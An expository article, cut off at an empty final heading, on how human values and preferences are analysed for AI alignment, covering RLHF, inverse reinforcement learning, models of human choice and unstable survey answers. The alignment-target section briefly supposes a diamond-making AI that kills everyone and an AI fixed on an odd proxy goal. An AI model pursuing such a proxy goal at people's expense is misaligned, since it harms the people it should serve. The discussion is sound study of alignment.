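# Mapping human values: how values and preferences are analysed as inputs to AI alignment

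## What does it mean to map human values, and what would an AI do with the map?

Mapping human values means working out what people's values are, how minds produce them and how to measure them, precisely enough for a computer to use the result. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. Their work now has a practical use in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Developers already train chatbots on records of which answers people prefer, and some researchers hope that more capable systems will one day pursue human values directly. Both uses require someone to decide what counts as evidence of a value.

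### One smoker, four answers

Suppose someone wants to quit smoking but still smokes, and an AI assistant does their shopping. Whether the assistant should buy another packet of cigarettes depends on where it looks for the person's values.

An AI shopping for a smoker would buy the cigarettes if it went by the person's choices, but probably not if it went by what the person says. This conflict is common. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a national survey that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

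What people say they want also depends on the question. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial with smokers in the Philippines. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, 72% of the smokers surveyed wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only about 18% wanted to stop now.

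Choices are no steadier. The three economists offered some of these smokers a savings account in which they would deposit their own money and lose it to charity unless they passed a urine test for nicotine after six months. About 11% of those offered the account signed up, and 66% of those who signed up failed to quit. An observer who trusts only choices has to explain both the decision to sign up and the conflicting decision to smoke.

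Perhaps the assistant should go by how much the smoker enjoys the cigarette, which can differ from how much the smoker wants it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that the brain's dopamine system drives the "wanting" of a drug and not the liking of it, and that in vulnerable people repeated use strengthens the wanting while the liking stays level or falls. In one experiment they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more often. Robinson and Berridge intend their theory to explain compulsive addiction, which they think many drug users never develop, so it may not apply to every smoker who fails to quit.

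That leaves the ideal the person would stand by on reflection. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an "unwilling addict", who craves a drug but wants to resist the craving. The addict regards the craving as "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt, quoted in Pomona College course notes). Frankfurt's "wanton" also has conflicting desires, but doesn't care which one he acts on. Real smokers differ in a similar way. In *Neural Responses to Smoking Stimuli Are Influenced by Smokers' Attitudes*, Stippekohl, Winkler and colleagues (2012) sorted volunteers into smokers content with their habit and smokers unhappy with it. An assistant that learned only from purchases would infer that both groups have the same values. Asking smokers how they feel about the habit helps, but a contented smoker may well tell a doctor that he is unhappy with it.

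### Values and preferences

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting across many situations. Health is one of a smoker's values if it affects what they eat and whether they take the stairs, as well as whether they smoke. A preference is narrower and ranks one option above another, such as smoking this cigarette above not smoking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes them as subjective comparative evaluations. This makes them different from choices, because the evaluation behind a choice can't be directly observed.

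Scholars disagree about what values are, which affects how they would measure them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws heavily on the anthropologist David Graeber, who separated three senses of the word. In sociology, values are conceptions of what is ultimately good, proper or desirable. In economics, an object's value is how much people would give up to get it. In linguistics, a word's value comes from how it differs from other words. Cigarettes can have value in the economic sense even to a smoker who thinks them worthless in the sociological one. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as beliefs, closely linked to emotion, that guide a person's actions. In his theory, every culture shares the same basic values but individuals rank them differently, so a questionnaire is a sensible way to measure them. Graeber thought of value as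 the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in some form their society recognises. A researcher who accepts his view will want to watch a community at work and will doubt that a questionnaire captures much.

The meaning of "preference" also varies. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines it broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. By this definition, a smoker's craving and wish to quit are both preferences. In the narrower sense, a preference is a ranking of one option above another, and the craving and the wish are each at most a reason for such a ranking.

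Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices and call these revealed preferences. Stated preferences are the ones people report when asked. Franklin and colleagues criticise both, because people choose with limited time and knowledge and so make mistakes, and their answers may be dishonest or change with the wording of the question. Industry mostly relies on revealed preferences. Companies that build recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video, have largely dropped users' own ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. That is a fair test if the company wants to predict behaviour, but by the same test a smoker's wish to quit would count for little, because smokers who want to quit often keep smoking.

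### How preferences became training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate or rank highly. Developers use it when they have no correct answer to check against, such as when judging which of two poems is better. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's judgments on pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score highly.

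The scores come from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. When a rater picks A, training widens the gap a little. When a rater picks B, training narrows it about 2.7 times as strongly, because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

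The formula doesn't account for why people disagree. It gives the same scores whether a split of 73 to 27 arises because 27 people in a hundred have different values or because a hundred like-minded people each make mistakes about a quarter of the time.

Researchers who train on such scores effectively treat them as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a utility function can represent anyone's preferences if they meet four conditions, and that rational choice then amounts to maximising expected utility. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity and independence concern choices between gambles. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on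 RLHF that essentially none of this holds for the people who label training data. Their preferences drift while they work and change with the framing, and a single number has to reflect honesty, tone, length and the rater's own culture.

Two more terms, reward function and value function, come from reinforcement learning, and neither refers to a value in the sense that health is one. A reward function gives the signal an agent trains on. A value function is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. In chess, the reward might be one point for a win, given at the end of the game, while the value function scores a position on move twenty by how likely it is to lead to a win. Lambert complains that modern training practice treats rewards and human preferences as interchangeable, even though rewards are a convenience for optimising and preferences are relational and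 unstable. He also observes that the purpose of RLHF has shifted from aligning models with human preferences towards making models effective. A crude score may be enough for that second purpose.

### Can the target wait?

Two proposals argue that AI researchers need a better understanding of what people value and prefer. In a 2023 blog post, Beren Millidge, who works across neuroscience and machine learning, asked for the "computational anatomy" of human values, meaning an account of what a value is computationally, how it forms and how the brain uses it to guide action. Millidge's answer, which is openly speculative, is that values reside mainly in concepts people learn through language. In a short paper a year earlier, Franklin and colleagues called for a new multidisciplinary field, Preference Science, to study how AI systems change what people prefer. They think any attempt to align an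 AI with human preferences is futile if it ignores the AI's power to alter those preferences.

Alignment researchers often put such questions off. They distinguish the alignment target, meaning what an aligned AI should pursue or respect, from the method of making it do so, and many would work on the method first. They reason that even a good account of human values can't be used if nobody can yet make an AI reliably pursue any goal.

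Millidge thinks this order of work is a mistake, because the target and the method may not be fully separable. The argument is based on a common pattern in computer science, where a problem that looks hopeless in its general form often becomes manageable once one uses facts about the particular case. Aligning an AI to human values is a particular case of aligning it to any goal whatever. Humans are a working example of this case, since they are intelligent agents who acquire values and at least partly act on them, and knowing how they do it might suggest an easier way to train a machine. Millidge concedes that a sufficiently powerful alignment technique could install any set of values, and claims only that researchers need not solve the general problem before they can align an AI to human values.

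Some researchers firmly hold the opposing view. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, in a 2023 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, wrote "No need to solve human values." They aimed to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe, and assumed that the hard philosophical questions could wait until they had done so. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* goes further in separating alignment from human values. It sketches a way to train an AI that makes lots of diamonds, and in its scenario it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone. Choosing diamonds as the goal removes the complexity of human value and isolates the question of whether training can fix an AI on the intended goal rather than an odd proxy for it.

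This makes sense as a test of method, because a diamond is a physical thing and the experimenter can define success in advance. In the smoker's case, defining success is a large part of the difficulty.

How much that matters depends on the AI's job. The shopping assistant will soon face the smoker's conflict, but an AI that does safety research needs to take a position on few such questions. It has to be honest with its overseers and avoid disasters, and people who disagree about most things can agree on those requirements.

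Putting off the choice of target has a further problem, which would remain even if Millidge's neuroscience turned out to be wrong. RLHF can pass on only what fits into a single score. It looks neutral because the same code can align the model to somebody else if the raters are changed, but if people's values don't fit into a single score, a developer who picks RLHF has already decided something about the target.

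### What alignment papers mean by values

Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment to check how researchers handle the question in practice. Two annotators answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. The table shows the main results and how well the annotators agreed.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ (mean) | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
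| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Names no particular group of humans | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The first three rows together show that most of these researchers measured preferences without defining what they were measuring. Only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead. Some researchers had also stopped asking people which answer was better and used language models to judge instead.

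Some researchers deliberately don't specify whose values they mean. Leike and colleagues, in a 2018 paper in the sample, described their approach as agnostic about ethical paradigms and users' preferences, provided someone supplies enough feedback. A researcher who believes the target can be chosen later has no reason to name a population. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

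The sample skews the result towards preferences. Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers from the line of work that produced RLHF, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citations and kept the ones that treat values as a central concern. People who cite RLHF papers tend to do RLHF, and Smart and colleagues say the high figure for utility maximisation is no surprise. So the 82% describes one large family of methods up to 2024, not how alignment researchers in general think about values now. The sampling explains the 79% less well, because Smart and colleagues had already excluded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and nothing about RLHF prevents a researcher from defining a term.

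The annotations are less reliable than the percentages suggest. When most papers get the same answer, raw agreement can be high by chance. Two annotators who each answered "measurable" at random for 90% of papers would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α correct for this, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and most of the values in the table are low. But on such lopsided questions, a handful of disagreements can sharply lower both scores. An alternative statistic that allows for the skew gives 0.78 on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 0.50 on whether it defines them. It gives only 0.02 on whether values are static, so the 53% in that row means very little.

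Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. They also report that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters left it out. If those 29 papers made up the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

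An earlier review found similar vagueness using a different search method. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched a general database of computer science papers up to November 2023, rather than starting from RLHF papers, and analysed 172 of them. They examined definitions of value alignment, not of values, and one person did the coding. They found the definitions "diverse and often shallow", even though their screening had favoured papers that attempted a definition.

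## Can an AI work out values from what people choose?

RLHF learns from people's judgments of a model's answers. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, learns from whatever people do. It observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function the agent is pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with a reward function and works out how to behave. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

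Copying people's behaviour would be simpler than working out their values, but a car that copies a human driver can't drive better than the driver, and it may fail on a kind of road the driver never used. If the car's software could infer the driver's goals, it could make its own plan to achieve them.

### Noisy rationality

To get from behaviour to rewards, an observer has to assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. The simplest assumption is that they always pick the best option, but then the observer can't explain even one slip. Researchers usually assume noisy rationality instead, which means that people pick better options more often. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the most popular formula:

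P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the total reward, now and later, that the person can expect after taking action a. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better action.

For a smoker deciding whether to light up, the formula becomes

P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is Q(smoke) minus Q(refrain). This is the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF with β added. Suppose the smoker lights up on 73 of 100 occasions. Then β × gap must be about 1. A gap of 10 with a β of 0.1 fits, which describes a careless person with a strong preference. A gap of 0.1 with a β of 10 fits equally well, and describes a careful person who hardly minds either way.

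This ambiguity doesn't matter if the person is equally careful in every choice, because scaling all the rewards up or down doesn't change their order. But if someone chooses a house carefully and a cigarette carelessly, the observer can't compare the strengths of the two preferences.

A worse problem is that, with any positive β, the formula assigns a higher value to the option the person picks more often. It therefore can't describe someone who smokes most evenings but would rather not smoke.

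### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an AI could learn about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They divide the person into a reward function and a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. By behaviour they mean a complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose that the AI already knows the whole policy and only has to find the planner and reward function behind it.

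Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any policy, every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs that policy. The AI can't avoid the risk by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the AI does, under some reward function it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

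When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they construct three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be.

Suppose someone smokes after dinner but never in the car with the children. The table gives the reward for each action in the two situations.

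| Explanation | After dinner: smoke | After dinner: refrain | In the car: smoke | In the car: refrain | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and outputs the policy |

All three explanations predict the smoker's behaviour perfectly, but each would lead a helpful AI to act differently. If the AI believed the rational explanation, it would pass the cigarettes after dinner. If it believed the anti-rational one, it would hide them after dinner and offer them in the car. If it believed the indifferent one, it would have no reason to do anything.

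Most people would give a fourth explanation, that the smoker cares about their own health and the children's but gives in after dinner because the pleasure is immediate and the harm is decades away. Simplicity doesn't favour this explanation. Running a pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to that minimum. The sensible pair has to reproduce the same policy and also record which actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

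Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about the absurd pairs for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. As support, they note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that participants in one experiment changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument.

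Their conclusion would still hold if the conjecture were false, because the sensible pair would then be only as simple as the absurd ones. They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the complexity. So for every sensible account of the smoker, there is another about as simple in which the smoker wants to ruin their health and is systematically bad at it.

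The theorem leaves open that people have values and that others can infer them. People judge what others want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The argument resembles David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be. An AI needs normative assumptions too, and its designers have to supply them.

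### Supplying the missing assumption

One option is to write known biases from psychology into the planner. To test how much this would help, Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, then tried to infer each person's rewards. When they wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the result could be worse than the AI's initial guess. In many cases it was enough to get the type of bias right, even with the wrong strength.

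They also found that a bias can help an observer who knows about it. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. Watching short-sighted drivers gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function. Similarly, if an AI knew that a smoker cared little about the distant future, one evening without a cigarette would be strong evidence that the smoker cared about their health.

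Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Experimenters could ask people for theirs, but they would then have to assume something about the biases in the answers. The simulations therefore show how much a correct assumption about biases helps in inferring a reward function, but they don't show how to find that assumption.

Another option is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from many similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives a reason to expect this difficulty, because the same data also fit the absurd planners.

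An AI that listens to what people say still has to make assumptions about their values. Speaking is an action, so a complete policy already includes everything a person would say, and the theorem applies to it as well. A smoker who says "I want to quit" may mean it, or may only want to please the doctor. The remark is evidence of what the smoker wants only if the AI assumes that people usually mean such things. This assumption is modest and often correct, but it is still normative. Armstrong's later proposal for combining a person's conflicting preferences also relies on assumptions that its designers choose.

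The theorem leaves more room for evidence from inside the head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. These opposite motives produce the same call. Someone who could read the algorithm Alice was running could tell them apart if its variables meant what their names suggested, but variables in a brain don't have names.

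### How wrong can the assumption be?

Any model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward, and proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joystick. For any model and any data, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and whose most likely choices are exactly those in the data, but whose rewards the observer would still get badly wrong. The squared error would be more than half the largest possible. Such a person would be very odd, though, because they would be drawn to the exact joystick angles in the data and not to the angles right beside them.

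The encouraging result needs a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where c is a positive constant that depends on how sharply behaviour responds to rewards. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the rewards. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, although they also built a simple navigation problem that violates it.

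The researchers then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the position of the pad. Its inferences became more accurate as the researchers shifted its model from near-perfect play towards how these people played, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred position.

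This helps with tasks that have a known goal. The researchers knew where the pad was, so they could tell that the players were crashing by mistake. Their proofs also assume that the data would identify the true rewards if the model of the person were correct, so someone with roughly the right planner can get roughly the right values. But researchers can't tell from behaviour which planner is roughly right, because an anti-rational planner may fit it perfectly.

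### Predicting values nobody has shown

Even if an AI has the right planner, a person's choices show only a small part of what they care about. Most people, for example, have never made a choice that shows how they feel about a scorpion in the bedroom. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. It argues, as de Font-Reaulx first did in a 2023 workshop poster, that an AI can solve the problem because people's values depend on one another. The paper uses "value" broadly to mean how good or bad a person would judge any outcome to be, including one they have never thought about.

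De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health. Many values are instrumental in this way. They come from more basic values together with beliefs about what leads to what. The value of an outcome o is then

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on another outcome is the difference o makes to its probability, multiplied by how much the person cares about it.

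Suppose Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Catching flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%, so its impact is 0.06 × 100 = 6. If she dislikes needles enough to set r at −1, the vaccine is worth 5 to her. An AI that knew her views on flu could predict that she would want the vaccine without seeing her choose one. It could also infer her dislike of flu from her choice to be vaccinated. An ordinary utility function doesn't allow this, because it records that she values the vaccine but not why.

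The idea is plausible, and it would help most with events that have never happened, because an AI has no earlier examples of them to learn from. But de Font-Reaulx reports no experiment, and the scorpion example is an easy case. Anyone could make the same prediction by assuming that strangers share their dislikes. A harder test would use people with unusual values or beliefs, such as someone who keeps scorpions as pets.

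Reasoning backwards from Miriam's vaccination also can't separate her values from her beliefs. Her choice fits a fear of flu worth 100 and a belief that the vaccine cuts her risk by 6 points, but it fits a fear worth 200 and a believed cut of 3 points just as well. This is much the same trade-off as the one between β and the reward.

The smoker who values health and knows that cigarettes damage it is an even harder case. The formula gives smoking a low value unless r is large. An AI that sees the smoker light up anyway will infer that they either love cigarettes or don't believe the warnings, because the formula doesn't allow for a lapse. The formula also doesn't fit the cocaine users who called a button worthless but kept pressing it.

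So the claim that values have a rational structure is an assumption about the planner. It may be a good one, but it doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. De Font-Reaulx leaves open the related question of whether an AI should help someone smoke if they do it only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

### From prospect theory to Centaur

Psychologists have become much better at predicting choices. The best-known theory of how people choose between gambles is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and give small probabilities too much weight.

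Chan and colleagues use a simplified version, in which a gain of r feels like log(1 + r) and a loss of r feels like −c log(1 + r). Suppose someone with c = 2 is offered a bet on a fair coin that would win them £110 or lose them £100. The gain feels like 4.71 and the loss like −9.23, for an average of −2.26, so they refuse. With c = 1, the average would be slightly above zero and they would accept.

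The person may have refused because they really do mind losses that much. In that case the formula belongs in the reward function, and an AI acting for them should refuse too. Or they may care only about money and misjudge the bet because of a bias, in which case the formula belongs in the planner and the AI should accept. The two accounts are mathematically equivalent and predict the same choice in every possible bet, so more data on the person's choices can't show which is right.

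More data have improved the predictions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 choices between gambles. From these choices, the network learned prospect theory's S-shaped curve for gains and losses, along with patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed.

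*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) covers much more than gambling. The researchers converted 160 psychology experiments into text, including tests of memory, learning and decision-making. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The researchers used it to train Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what each participant did next.

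The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually did. Centaur scored 0.44, psychologists' specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

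Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data, which included experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option task it scored 0.42 (lower is better), while Llama scored 0.62 and a specialised model 0.98. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

### What critics say about Centaur

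Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. The critique *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects this, arguing that Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says the results may partly reflect learning specific to the dataset. Bowers and colleagues, as cited in University of Edinburgh lecture slides, object that Centaur is theory-free and that nobody has tested it severely.

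Other critics suspected that Centaur might be continuing the pattern of a person's earlier choices without using information about the task. They found that in some experiments it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only those choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing when the researchers removed the instructions, but did worse than guessing when they also blanked out what participants had seen and the results of their choices. This is good evidence that the smaller models, at least, were not just continuing a pattern.

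Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on familiar experiments. On 18 new experiments, larger models did clearly better, but only three of their fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one. They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is, so that psychologists can see how much a theory has left to explain, but they don't regard the models as explanations.

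### What the 2026 models add

Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare raw language models with the assistants developers make from them. The assistants were consistently a little worse at predicting people's responses. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may remove the biases that shape human decisions. Whether losing these biases is bad depends on which human choices are mistakes.

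They also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this made almost no difference. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had more success with people's past behaviour. They gave 601 people several tasks each and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. On tasks that involved risk or delay, the model scored 0.889 with no record of the person's choices, 0.858 with somebody else's record and 0.790 with the person's own (lower is better).

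This comes closer than Centaur to detecting values, because a value carries over from one situation to another. The gains were much smaller on tasks the model hadn't trained on. Cross-Centaur did better on nine of the twelve tasks, and worse on three, than a version of Centaur that the researchers had built on the same smaller model. Two of those three tasks, choosing between gambles and dividing money between oneself and someone else, are among the most direct tests of preference in the set.

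Better results wouldn't show that an AI had worked out a person's values, because biases also carry over from one kind of choice to another. A person who is short-sighted about money may also be short-sighted about cigarettes, and a model could learn this pattern without any evidence of whether the person endorses it.

A future model that predicted every choice a smoker would ever make would have the smoker's complete policy, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann's observer started with. It could even predict what the smoker would say if asked whether smoking was a mistake. But it would still need a reason to treat that answer as better evidence of the smoker's values than the smoker's next purchase of cigarettes.

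## When people are asked what they prefer, do their answers measure anything stable?

A smoker's answer about quitting is good evidence of what the smoker values only if it doesn't depend much on when or how someone asks. If the smoker says "I want to quit" on Monday and "I'm happy as I am" on Thursday, an AI given only one of those answers could easily act on the wrong one. Political scientists and psychologists were testing whether such answers were stable decades before developers began training language models on them.

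### Answers that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In 1964 he reported that people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

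John Zaller later offered a kinder explanation: people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone asked about a cigarette tax might think of hospital costs one month and of a hard-up neighbour who smokes the next. Such answers vary, but with enough interviews a researcher could infer the mix of thoughts behind them. Zaller has since written that this work understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words in a survey.

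Other researchers attributed unstable answers to vague questions, which even someone with a firm opinion may answer differently on different days. If they are right, averaging a person's answers to several questions on the same subject should reveal the opinion.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested whether vague questions explain why people's answers change, using 475 Americans who answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. On a single question, the correlation between the two years averaged 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Averaging each person's answers to all four questions raised it to 0.61. For the averaged answers, the correlation was 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate was further left on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who knew it on none. If vague questions were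 the main problem, the averaged answers should have been about equally stable for everyone.

From this and other surveys, Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. The people with stable views were mainly those who agreed with their party, and some of them may have adopted its positions rather than formed their own. A developer who kept only stable answers to political questions might therefore end up with answers mostly from loyal party supporters.

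### One preference, two answers

People can also contradict themselves within an hour, on questions as plain as what a bet is worth. In the first experiment in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students chose between imaginary bets such as these:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
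| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet was rare, and 83% of the students never did it.

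On average, the students priced safe bets 7 cents below their average payout and long shots $3.56 above it. For the pair in the table, that would mean prices of about $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot, so someone who chose the safe bet would be giving up the bet they valued more. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of not winning it. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

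Carelessness can't explain much of these reversals. The students said they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. In another of the experiments, 14 students played for real money and had three chances to consider each answer. When they chose the safe bet, they still asked more for the long shot 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. The two psychologists' later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals in Las Vegas.

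Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed one of the students whose prices contradicted their choices. He had chosen the safer of two bets all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. Asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah." He gave much the same answers every time, even though his prices contradicted his choices. His case illustrates a constructed preference, which a person forms when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

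A change of wording can also change people's answers. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain one, in which 400 people would die. No student saw both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular student gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

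Sometimes a clearer question shows what people prefer. In another of the experiments, 73% of students made a pair of choices that together gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% made the pair that gave them the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman combined the amounts for a new group, all 86 students took the better option. The students clearly preferred more money to less, but the first question had obscured this. The disease problem is harder, because both descriptions are accurate and neither is obviously clearer.

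### From surveys to RLHF

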